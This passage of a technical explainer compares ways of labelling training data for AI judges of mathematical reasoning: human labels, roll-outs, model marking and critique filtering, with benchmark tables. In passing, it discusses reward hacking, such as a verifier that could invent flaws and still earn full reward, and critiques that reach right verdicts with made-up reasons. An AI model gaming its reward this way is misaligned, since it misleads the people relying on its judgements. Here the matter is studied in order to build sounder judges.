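| Model marking | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 65.3% |
| Roll-outs (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Roll-outs (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 64.3% |

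The judge trained on human labels scored highest on ProcessBench with the fewest samples, and its lead came from the harder problems. On grade-school problems, the judge trained on Qwen's roll-outs had the highest F1, 74.0 against 68.2 for the human-labelled one. On the Olympiad-level problems of OlympiadBench, the human-labelled judge scored 50.7, the judge trained on model-marked data 39.4 and the judge trained on roll-outs 19.4. The human-labelled data, PRM800K, contains only MATH problems, so what the judge learned from it carried over to harder problems.

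The judge trained on Qwen's roll-outs rejected nearly half of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, perhaps because roll-outs on hard problems often fail even when they start from sound steps.

In best-of-8 selection, all four judges scored below majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and scored 66.2%. Perfect selection would have scored 74.7%.

### Why best-of-8 gave a different order

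On best-of-8, the judge trained on Qwen's roll-out labels scored only one point higher on average than the judge trained on human labels. About two-thirds of that gap comes from one test set, Minerva Math, where it scored 41.9% against 37.1%. The human-labelled judge was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench.

There is also reason to expect the two tests to disagree. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, and models often reach a right answer through a wrong step. Suppose one of eight solutions to a hard problem reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, while the other seven reach wrong answers through errors too subtle for the judge. A judge that notices the faulty reasoning will pick one of the seven and lose the point, while a more lenient judge may miss it and pick the right answer.

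ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. Based on the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report, the judge trained on PRM800K located the error in about 174 of them and the one trained on Math-Shepherd in about 19. The judges trained on human labels, on model marking and on Qwen's roll-outs ranked in the opposite order on these solutions from their order in best-of-8. Leniency alone isn't enough for a good best-of-8 score, though, because the Math-Shepherd judge came last on both tests.

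Some process reward models have in effect become answer checkers. Researchers looked at where each model gave its lowest step score, which has the most influence on the product of the step scores. For four existing open models, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The researchers multiplied step scores in the main comparison, which put roll-out judges at a disadvantage, so the way scores were combined doesn't explain the roll-out judge's lead. A roll-out score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times. Five steps that each score 0.8 have a product of 0.33, although the estimated chance of success is still 0.8. In a separate test, roll-out judges did better when only the last score counted, while judges trained on human labels or model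 marking did better with the product or the minimum.

Best-of-8 can also hide large differences in skill. Xie and colleagues applied it to solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model and averaged the step scores. Their judge, trained on 128,000 solutions with repaired roll-out labels, reached 75.9%, and the Qwen team's released 7B judge reached 76.1%. On ProcessBench, the two judges scored 57.4 and 73.5, respectively.

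These results give a developer who only needs correct final answers little reason to use roll-out labels, because majority voting did better and needs no judge. ProcessBench is the more relevant test for marking proofs or finding errors.

### What the comparison held constant

The model-marked and roll-out sets contain the same problems and solutions, so the 6.4-point difference in their ProcessBench results is good evidence that this model's marking trained a better error finder than these roll-outs did.

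The ten-point lead of human labels over model marking is harder to interpret, because PRM800K, the human-labelled set, has different problems and all its solutions come from one model based on GPT-4. Its smaller size and narrower range of problems should have hurt the judge trained on it, which makes the lead more impressive. But OpenAI also selected solutions with convincing wrong answers, and such hard-to-spot errors might train a good judge whether people or models labelled them.

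To separate these effects, a team could have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mark PRM800K's solutions and train a judge on the result. It could also pay people to mark some of the 860,000 Qwen solutions. Zhang and colleagues did neither, so their comparison shows that PRM800K was the better training set for locating errors, and only suggests that human marking was the reason.

The quality of model-generated labels also depends on which model produces them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when the researchers prompted it to judge directly, while the judge trained on its labels scored 46.5. The trained judge was also more lenient than its teacher on Omni-MATH, where it found 22.3% of first errors compared with the teacher's 36.6%.

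### Keeping labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues next combined their two kinds of machine label in a consensus filter. They kept a solution only if the roll-outs and the marking model identified the same first wrong step or both found no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed.

Agreement is informative because two labellers that make unrelated mistakes seldom make the same one. Suppose a solution has five steps, so there are six possible verdicts. Let the roll-outs be right with probability p and the marking model with probability q, and let their wrong verdicts fall evenly on the other five. The share of solutions on which they agree is

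pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/5

and the share of kept labels that are right is pq divided by this sum. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the filter keeps 34% of the solutions, and 88% of the kept labels are right.

Real labellers make related mistakes, which the filter can't remove. When a solution reaches the right answer through a subtle error, the roll-outs may succeed from every step and the marking model may miss the error too. Both methods then label the solution correct, and the false label stays in the training set.

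On ProcessBench, the judge trained on the filtered set did much better than the one trained on all the roll-out labels and about as well as the one trained on all the model-marked data. The filter saves training time but no labelling, because both methods must label every solution before their labels can be compared. At this scale, a developer who already had the marking model's labels would have gained little on ProcessBench by adding roll-outs.

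The researchers then built a larger set of 3 million samples, of which 1.5 million passed the filter. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. The two had performed about equally before, probably because noise hid the difference. If three of eight roll-outs succeed from a correct step in a hard problem, its soft label is 0.375, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would count the step as an error.

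Requiring more successful roll-outs before calling a step correct didn't help either. On the 3 million unfiltered samples, both test scores fell as the requirement rose, so the best rule was to accept a step after a single success.

The team's released judges used the filter and hard labels. The 7B version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, above majority voting. It located the error in about 290 of the 521 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. A 72B version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 69.3% in best-of-8.

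### What changed in later judges

Later judges trained on machine labels also scored above the 56.5 of the original judge, which was trained on human labels. Duan and colleagues trained another judge on PRM800K, which gives a second reference point. All the judges below have about 7 billion parameters.

| Judge | Training labels | Starting model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, PRM800K | People | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 56.5 |
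| Duan and colleagues, PRM800K | People | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 56.0 |
| Duan and colleagues, 100,000 solutions | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Roll-outs confirmed by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.5 |
| ActPRM | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 75.0 |
| ActPRM-X | QwQ-32B, after the Qwen team's labels | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 76.0 |

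ActPRM-X started from the Qwen team's finished judge, so its score of 76.0 doesn't measure what one labelling method can do by itself. Further training on about 563,000 solutions marked by QwQ-32B added 2.5 points.

The two smaller experiments by Duan and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Both used the same starting model with several output heads, which scored 56.0 when trained on human labels and 67.3 when trained on labels from QwQ-32B. The machine-labelled set was smaller, so quantity cannot explain the gain. But its problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, and its solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The 11-point difference therefore combines the effects of changing the labeller, the problems and the solver.

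The choice of labelling model probably explains much of the difference. Prompted as a judge, QwQ-32B scored 81.6 on ProcessBench, 20 points more than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge on 860,000 solutions marked by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and it scored only 46.5. Human labels beat model marking in their January 2025 study, but that result applies to a marking model that later models have surpassed. All the judges in the table that were trained on machine labels scored below QwQ-32B.

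PRM800K may also have become less useful for training for reasons unrelated to its labels. Its solutions date from 2023, and judges trained on older models' answers tend to do worse on newer models' answers. None of these studies collected new human labels on NuminaMath solutions, so they don't show whether people still have an advantage when labeling the same material.

### Getting more out of the human labels

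A judge's score also depends on how a team trains it on PRM800K. The Qwen team trained its judge to classify steps as right or wrong and counted neutral steps as right. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) kept the three original labels and trained the same base model to predict a number for each step. ProcessBench F1 rose from 56.5 to 60.6.

Most of this gain seems to come from a stricter judge. On Omni-MATH, the share of first errors found rose from 29.8% to 49.7%, while the share of sound solutions accepted fell from 86.1% to 57.3%. The narrower gap between these two accuracies helps F1, but their ordinary average fell on all four parts of ProcessBench, by 9 points on OlympiadBench. The judge may have become stricter because neutral steps now had a middling target score, which would bring harmless steps closer to the cut-off for an error.

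Pisano and Navigli then added labels produced by a program. They used planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks or moving parcels between cities, written in a formal language called PDDL. A PDDL problem specifies a starting state, a goal and the conditions under which each action is possible. A search program can find the shortest plan from any state, and this makes it possible to grade an action exactly:

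| Score | Meaning of the action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible in the current state, such as lifting a block with another on top |
| 0.25 | Possible, but makes the goal unreachable |
| 0.5 | The best plan must then return to an earlier state |
| 0.75 | Valid, but not part of any shortest plan |
| 1 | Part of a shortest plan |

At each state, the generator tries several random actions, grades them, and uses a template to turn each into a sentence. It then takes the best action and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. This produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems without using graphics processors.

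The researchers mixed these steps into existing training sets. They tested the resulting judges on ProcessBench and MR-Ben. Both benchmarks require judges to find the first error, but many MR-Ben questions come from fields such as medicine, physics and logic.

| Original training labels | Base model | ProcessBench F1, before and after | MR-Ben outside mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
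| People (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Roll-outs (Math-Shepherd) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| Filtered roll-outs (released Qwen judge) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

In mathematics, the planning data helped the weak Math-Shepherd judge most and barely helped the strong Qwen judge. With human labels and the Qwen base model, the gain came mainly from easier problems. F1 rose from 70.4 to 77.3 on grade-school problems but fell from 53.2 to 51.6 on Omni-MATH.

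The improvement outside mathematics is more useful because PRM800K contains only mathematics. Pisano and Navigli suggest that checking whether an action is allowed trains the judges to check conditions, and that this skill carries over to ordinary prose. In 100 examples they read, the judges trained with planning data were better at detecting invalid assumptions and unjustified constraints. The experiment had no control that added a million steps of another kind, so part of the benefit may come from more varied data in general.

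### Pairs made from altered instructions

The Self-Taught Evaluator, which Meta introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to replace human preference labels entirely. It judges pairs, and its training data contains a critique as well as a verdict. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, describe the method:

1. A model picks out suitable instructions from a collection of real chats. The main experiment used 20,582 that it had classed as reasoning.
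2. The model answers each instruction. This is the better answer.
3. It writes a similar instruction with a different meaning and answers that as well as it can. This is the worse answer to the original instruction.
4. The current judge compares the two answers 15 times. The researchers keep one critique whose verdict is right, chosen at random, or discard the pair if every verdict is wrong.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the kept critiques, and the resulting judge writes the critiques for the next round.

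For the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8, the altered problem might be 3(x + 2) = x + 8. A correct solution to the altered problem gives x = 1, which is wrong for the original. The algebra has no errors, but the judge can reject the solution by comparing its first line with the original problem. Such a pair trains the judge more to check whether an answer addresses the question than to find a faulty step.

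Asking the model directly for a bad answer worked less well. One round of training on such answers gave a score of 80.7 on RewardBench, a test of pairwise judging, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions.

Wang and colleagues compared their synthetic labels with HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-annotated comparisons. They turned its ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness into preferences, then obtained critiques with the same procedure they used for the synthetic data. Both versions of the model started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

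| Labels | Training rounds | RewardBench overall | Difficult chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 |
| Altered instructions | 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 82.6 |
| People | 1 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| Altered instructions | 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 82.2 |
| People | 4 | 87.0 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| Altered instructions | 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 |

The study's introduction compares a score of 88.3 for the judge trained on synthetic data for five rounds with 85.6 for the one trained on human labels for one round. With equal training, the judge trained on human labels was 1.7 points ahead after one round and 0.7 points behind after four.

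Human labels gave better reasoning results than synthetic labels in every round. The synthetic judge's reasoning score peaked at 83.9 in the third round and fell to 81.0 by the fifth, while its score on difficult chat kept rising. This is consistent with altered instructions being a weak source of reasoning errors. In a separate one-round test, sampled solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, labelled by their final answers, raised the reasoning score to 83.0, compared with 81.6 for altered instructions, but gave a lower overall score.

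Mixing the two sources barely helped. Wang and colleagues tried five ratios of synthetic to human data, and the best two, 1:2 and 5:1, each scored 85.8, which is 0.2 above human labels alone. The 1:1 ratio scored 84.2 and 2:1 scored 83.3. Scores varied so unevenly with the ratio that the 0.2 gain is probably due to chance. On reasoning, no mixture matched the 86.7 scored with human labels alone.

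Even the fully synthetic version depended on people indirectly. Users wrote the original instructions, and the method needs a starting model that can already judge reasonably well.

### Swapping labels on the same chat pairs

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) compares label sources more directly, though for chat preferences rather than reasoning. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose the better answer in each of 155,577 pairs of chatbot answers on which users of the comparison site Arena had voted. It agreed with the user 68% of the time, which is a kappa of only about 0.36 if each position wins about half of the votes.

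Two users may reasonably prefer different answers, so a disagreement here doesn't mean that either label is wrong. But a step in solving an equation is either valid or invalid, so the 68% is weak evidence of how well Gemini would mark mathematics.

The researchers then trained small reward models, which give each answer a score, on random subsets of the data. To reflect the difference in price, they used 45,000 pairs with human labels and 110,000 other pairs with Gemini's labels. They tested the models on human preferences between answers to expert-level prompts. When every pair counted equally, the human labels alone gave the best result, and adding Gemini's labels made it worse. The test may favour human labels somewhat, because it too consists of votes by Arena users.

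The result changed when the team learned a separate weight for each training pair. Their method calculates how a small increase in a pair's weight would change the trained model's error on a separate target set, then raises the weight if the error would fall and lowers it otherwise. With these weights, training on Gemini's labels alone came much closer to matching the performance of training on human labels, and training on the mixture did better than either.

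The method still relies on human judgement, because the target set for this experiment contained 3,000 human preferences. In effect, it used a small set of trusted labels to select from the cheaper ones. A developer could try the same approach with step labels, using a few thousand expert-marked solutions as the target, but Driss and colleagues did not test that.

Researchers tested whether human chat preferences could train a reward model for science, mathematics and coding. Some of the target pairs came from PRM800K, and mathematical correctness determined which answer in those pairs was better. Trained on all 155,577 human-labelled pairs with equal weights, the model had a test loss of 0.663. A model that gave every pair even odds would have a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little about these subjects from the chat votes. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. Human labels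 from a different task can therefore be a poor source for judging technical work.

### Human labels as a seed

People can also label a first batch and then let a model trained on it label the rest. Zhang and colleagues called the efficient use of existing human labels largely unexplored and suggested extending the labels gradually. Ten months later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a system of this kind for proofs. They used it to train a verifier, their term for a judge, that works without a reference solution.

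They began with 17,503 problems from competitions and had a DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample from several areas of mathematics. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list the problems in a proof and give a score. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

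1 − |s′ − s|

provided the answer had the required format. A verifier that gave 0.5 to a proof scored 0 by an expert would therefore earn half the reward.

Under this reward, the verifier can invent a flaw in a proof that deserves 0 and still earn full marks for giving the right score. The experts therefore also scored the verifier's analyses on whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The team used these labels to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges another model's critique. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that the verifier could no longer earn full marks by inventing a flaw.

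The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier supplied the training reward as well as these quality figures, so some of the rise may come from the verifier adapting to the meta-verifier's mistakes.

As the model that wrote the proofs improved, its errors became harder for people to find. The team first helped its experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and the meta-verifier had already learned to do that, so the researchers went on to automate the labelling:

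1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks it m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

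DeepSeek's rule is much better than a majority vote over verdicts at catching errors that a model rarely detects. In the earlier example, where a model misses an error 80% of the time, a majority vote over five attempts missed it 94% of the time. Under DeepSeek's rule, if the meta-verifier recognises real errors reliably, the proof receives a 1 only when all five attempts miss the error, which happens 33% of the time. With 16 attempts, this falls to about 3%. The extra attempts also produce more false alarms, which is why the meta-verifier is needed.

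More attempts don't help with an error that the verifier never notices, perhaps because the experts' first batch contained no examples of it.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the automatic labels agreed well with experts. They didn't train a second verifier on human labels in those rounds, so it is unknown how the replacement affected the judge's accuracy.

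The finished system's proofs provide some indirect evidence that the verifier was reliable. The verifier's scores were the reward for training the proof writer, and at test time the system generated many proofs and kept revising the best-scoring ones. Experts who assessed the final proofs found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. A verifier that regularly approved flawed proofs would probably not have led to these results, although a strong starting model and a lot of computation also contributed.

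The experts' main contribution was to define and demonstrate good judging, first of proofs and then of critiques of proofs. The Self-Taught Evaluator had no comparable check on critiques, since it kept any that ended in the right verdict. DeepSeek's approach needs more expert work at the start, but each expert score of a critique helps train a model that can check critiques of new proofs.

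## Writing the critiques

A label gives the right verdict but no reason for it. In the pair from the first section, solution A of 3(x − 2) = x + 8 ends in x = 1, solution B ends in x = 7, and the label is "B". The following critique reaches that verdict:

> Solution A goes wrong in step 1. Subtracting x from both sides of 3x − 6 = x + 8 should give 4x − 6 = 8. Solution B is better.

But step 1 of solution A is correct. The mistake is in step 2, where the solver subtracts 6 instead of adding it. A filter that checks only the verdict would keep this critique, and SFT would then train the judge to write others like it.

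When a stronger teacher model or the judge itself writes the critiques, developers usually filter them by rejection sampling, so it matters how many bad ones get through.

### How many bad critiques pass the filter

Consider a simplified judge that finds the real reason with probability s and then always gives the right verdict. When it doesn't find the reason, it makes one up and in effect picks at random among m possible verdicts. The share of right verdicts that come with a made-up reason is

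[(1 − s)/m] / [s + (1 − s)/m]

If s is 0.5, the judge gets 75% of pairs right, and a third of the critiques that pass the filter are bad (0.25/0.75). Locating the first error in a four-step solution allows five possible verdicts, which lowers the share of bad critiques to 17%. For a ten-step solution, the share is 8%. The problem is therefore worst for pairwise data and correct-or-incorrect labels, which allow only two verdicts. On hard pairs, where s might be 0.2, two-thirds of the critiques that pass would be bad.

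Sampling several critiques per pair can make this worse. Suppose the judge understands half of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest. It writes four critiques for each pair, and the developer keeps one that has the right verdict, if there is one. This keeps a critique for every pair the judge understands, but also for 94% of the others, because four guesses are rarely all wrong. As a result, 48% of the kept critiques give a made-up reason. Keeping a pair only when all four verdicts are right would cut this to 6%, but it would also discard the pairs that the judge sometimes gets right for good reasons, and it may have the most to learn from those.

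Showing each pair in both orders and requiring two right verdicts removes guesses that depend on position, but not the false claim about step 1, which favours solution B in either order. If the data includes the error's location, a better check is to make the judge name the faulty step as well as the better solution. In the first example, with s at 0.5 and four steps to choose from, this reduces the share of bad critiques from 33% to 11%.

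Real judges don't flip coins, so these figures are only illustrations, but the problem does occur. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B compared two answers about how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One answer correctly gave 6.62 hours. The other divided by 3,600 where it should have multiplied, and got about five minutes. In a sampled critique, Qwen3-8B chose the correct answer but called the five-minute figure "factually correct", basing its choice on presentation and on the usual rounding of the speed of light.

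### Critiques from a stronger model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, used a teacher model to train SFR-Judge, a family of judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. They collected existing datasets with verdicts from people or models, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write 20 critiques for each item. Critiques with the right verdict became the preferred outputs for DPO. The rest became the rejected outputs, whereas rejection sampling followed by SFT would have discarded them.

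The finished set contained 680,000 preference pairs of three kinds:

- *Critique pairs* (70%) contrast a critique that ends in the right verdict with one that ends in the wrong verdict.
- *Verdict pairs* (15%) contain the same judgements without the critiques, and the prompt asks only for a verdict.
- *Deduction pairs* (15%) reverse the task. The model receives the problem, a critique and a verdict, and has to reconstruct the answers that they describe. The original answers are the preferred output, and an attempt by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the rejected one.

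A deduction item for the equation might contain the critique "Solution A subtracts 6 in step 2 instead of adding it, so B is better". The model would have to write both solutions, with that mistake in A. This task is meant to train it to connect a judgement with the content of the answers.

A critique may contain hundreds of tokens, but only one or two express the verdict, so most of the training signal goes into producing fluent text. Verdict pairs address this weakness. Wang and colleagues report that the pairs were critical to performance even when the judge wrote critiques at test time.

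DPO compares the judge in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. For an input x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the standard loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly training separates the two outputs. This loss can fall even if the preferred critique becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely still. The SFR-Judge team therefore added an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the preferred output. They justified this by treating such outputs as close to ideal, which is questionable for critiques that passed only a verdict check.

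On seven pairwise tests, the 8B judge averaged 80.9 and the 70B judge 84.3, compared with 76.8 for a prompted GPT-4o. Most of the tests cover chat, summaries, safety and similar material, so they are weak evidence of how well the judges mark mathematics. On all but one test, the team ran each judge with the two responses in both orders and reported the better result, which favours judges with a positional bias.

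The teacher's critiques may also be very different from what the student would write. Xu and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to avoid teachers, and add that the choice of teacher strongly affects the result. The largest SFR-Judge mostly avoided the mismatch because its starting model was also its teacher.

### Critiques from the judge in training

Xu and colleagues trained the FARE judges with repeated rejection sampling, in the same kind of loop as the Self-Taught Evaluator. The judge writes four critiques per item, and the researchers fine-tune it on one with the right verdict. Each round uses new items and continues from the latest weights instead of returning to the original model.

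Before each update, the researchers sort the items by how many of the four verdicts were right, starting with those where all four were. In a test with the 8B judge, this order raised ProcessBench F1 to 58.0, from 53.4 with random order, but lowered the average on pairwise tests from 61.5 to 61.1. The F1 gain may simply come from putting easy items before hard ones. The judge may also have benefited from seeing the soundest critiques first, since items with four right verdicts are the least likely to contain lucky guesses. But if that were the main reason, the pairwise scores should have gained most, because guessing succeeds most often on those tests.

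EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe, divides the critique into a plan and its execution. The training pairs cover about 17,600 chat instructions, with answers from the Self-Taught Evaluator's data, and 4,100 mathematics problems, with answers from generate-then-grade. The method then works as follows:

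1. The model reads only the instruction and writes five different plans for judging answers to it. It can't see the answers, so a plan can't simply rationalise a choice between them.
2. For each plan, it writes eight executions, four with the answers in each order. An execution applies the plan to the two answers and ends in a verdict.
3. Executions of the same plan that reach the right verdict become preferred outputs for DPO, and those that reach the wrong one become rejected outputs. If no execution reaches the right verdict, the item drops out.
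4. After a short SFT stage and a round of DPO, the improved judge writes new plans and executions for new items, and a second round of DPO follows.

For the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8, a plan might be for the judge to substitute each final answer into the equation, then look for the first invalid step in any solution whose answer doesn't satisfy it.

Saha and colleagues tested the parts of the method on RewardBench, using 2,500 mathematics problems for training and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the starting model.

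| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0 |
| Verdicts only | 86.2 |
| SFT on plans and executions with the right verdict | 86.8 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 90.5 |

SFT with written reasoning scored only 0.6 points higher than SFT on bare verdicts. Using DPO to contrast right and wrong judgements added another 3.7 points. The comparison did not include a DPO run on bare verdicts, so the larger gain may come more from DPO than from the plans.

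Fresh critiques from the updated judge also helped more than extra items did. With the full training data, the judge scored 92.3 after one round of DPO on 5,000 items and 92.5 after one round on 22,000. When the judge trained on 5,000 items wrote the critiques for the other 17,000 and then trained on them in a second round, its score rose to 93.9.

Free-form plans worked better than fixed formats. After SFT, judges with free-form plans scored 86.8, compared with 84.8 for those that had to write verification questions and 83.9 for those that had to list criteria.

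The gains were less consistent on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder. The judge built on Llama 3.1 scored 50.9, barely above the starting model's 50.3, because lower scores on knowledge and mathematics offset a rise from 36.7 to 50.0 on reasoning. The judge built on Llama 3.3 scored 56.6, up from its starting model's 48.6.

Separating the plan from its execution doesn't guarantee a sound critique. In the study's own example, the task is to extract a restaurant's name and type from a text about "a French pub called The Phoenix". The plan includes a reference answer that gives the type as "French pub", so the critique marks down both answers for writing "pub", which is a doubtful objection. The verdict is still right because one answer also includes a location and price range that the user didn't ask for. Filtering by verdict therefore wouldn't catch the problem. FARE's developers deliberately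 kept their judges from writing reference answers, arguing that a wrong reference can badly damage the judgement that follows.

### Training and judging without critiques

Direct judgement avoids unsound critiques altogether. Xu and colleagues deleted the critiques from part of each training batch and changed the prompts to match, for the same reason as the SFR-Judge team. They tried deleting critiques from five different shares of the batch, ranging from 30% to 70%.

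| Share of direct judgements | 8B: pairwise | 8B: ProcessBench | 20B: pairwise | 20B: ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.4 | 52.1 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| 40% | 61.1 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 82.5 |
| 50% | 61.6 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| 60% | 62.3 | 54.7 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| 70% | 62.7 | 56.5 | 71.6 | 84.7 |

The team chose 40% for the 8B judge and 60% for the 20B judge, but the table doesn't establish a best share. The 8B judge's overall averages at 40% and 70% were within 0.01 points of each other, and several scores fall and then rise again as the share grows. No run excluded direct judgements, so the experiment doesn't measure what they add.

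The researchers then asked the finished judges for verdicts without critiques, which makes them much faster.

| Judge | Output | Pairwise average | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | Critique and verdict | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| FARE-8B | Verdict only | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| FARE-20B | Critique and verdict | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| FARE-20B | Verdict only | 72.1 | 73.3 |

The 8B judge improved on all five pairwise tests. The 20B judge lost 11 points at locating errors. Its pairwise average stayed roughly level only because it gained 12 points on one test, which covers when a model should call an outside tool. It lost about 3.7 points on average across the other four.

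The verdict-only setting removed different things from the two judges. FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason privately before it answers, and the setting removed that reasoning as well as the critique. Xu and colleagues suspect that this explains the drop. The experiment therefore doesn't show how FARE-20B would do if it reasoned privately and then gave only a verdict.

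The 8B judge's gain from writing less is more surprising, since finding a wrong step would seem to require working through the solution. Possibly its critiques were often unsound. It began as a much weaker judge than the 20B model, so more of the critiques that passed its verdict filter probably reached the right verdict by luck, and training on them may have taught it to abandon correct initial judgments. The team didn't check whether the critiques were sound, so this remains a guess. A developer can test any finished judge for this problem with little compute by running it both ways.

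### Critiques from people

Human-written critiques don't depend on a verdict filter, but they are expensive, so they are scarce. The main public source is HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons in which annotators explained their preferences in writing. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 of its items. Of these, 1,536 concern science, technology or mathematics and 2,717 concern code, so most of the explanations are about general or multilingual chat.

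Imitating these critiques gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned two open models to reproduce each critique and verdict, then tested them on seven pairwise benchmarks. Gemma3-12B's average rose from 63.1 to 65.2, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 62.9 to 61.4. An annotator may notice an error that the model can't find. SFT can then teach the model to write critiques that report such errors without teaching it the reasoning needed to find them.

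If so, SFT on critiques should help least on items that require the most reasoning. The Qwen results partly fit this. The model lost 4.7 points on RM-Bench, which includes mathematics and code, and gained 4.9 on HREF, a test of instruction following. But Gemma gained slightly on RM-Bench and lost 3.3 points on a test of creative writing.

FARE also suggests that SFT itself is probably not the obstacle. It trained its judges only with SFT, and the 20B judge gained 10.5 points at locating errors in mathematics, but only 0.6 on RM-Bench. These judges learned from their own successful critiques and from far more items, including many about reasoning. It seems to matter more whether a judge could have produced the reasoning it learns to imitate.

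Human critiques can also be used to reward a judge, rather than as text for it to copy. RM-NLHF, an earlier method from 2026, uses reinforcement learning and adds a reward for critiques whose main arguments match those of the human annotator. For items without a human critique, a second model predicts this reward as a single number. RC-GRPO, also from 2026, breaks human critiques into separate reasons and rewards the judge for giving the same ones. It works only on items that have a human critique.

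### Turning human critiques into checklists

EnGRICH extends a small number of human critiques to a larger dataset. Li and colleagues combined the 12,000 HelpSteer3 items with 48,000 pairs that have only a verdict. Those pairs include 16,000 on general assistance, 8,000 on mathematics, and 6,000 each on code, safety, instruction following and writing.

A commercial model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turned the human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should make. The researchers then trained two helper models. One reads the question and both answers, without the label or the human critique, and writes a checklist of one to five points. The other compares the judge's critique with the checklist and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the score of the critique is

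q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For the equation, a checklist might contain three points: solution A should add 6 in step 2, its answer x = 1 fails when substituted, and solution B's answer x = 7 works. A critique that makes the first point, omits the second and wrongly denies the third scores 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. If it omitted the third point instead of denying it, it would score 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

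However, the formula counts only the points on the checklist. A critique that matched all three points but also invented a mistake in step 1 would still score 1. DeepSeek designed its meta-verifier to catch such invented mistakes.

The judge writes eight critiques for each pair. The reward is −1 for an output in the wrong format, 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 + 0.5q for a right verdict. A lucky guess still gets at least 1, but a sound critique can get up to 1.5. This difference matters most when all eight verdicts are right, because rewards based only on the label would then be equal and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. With the checklist, better critiques still get higher rewards.

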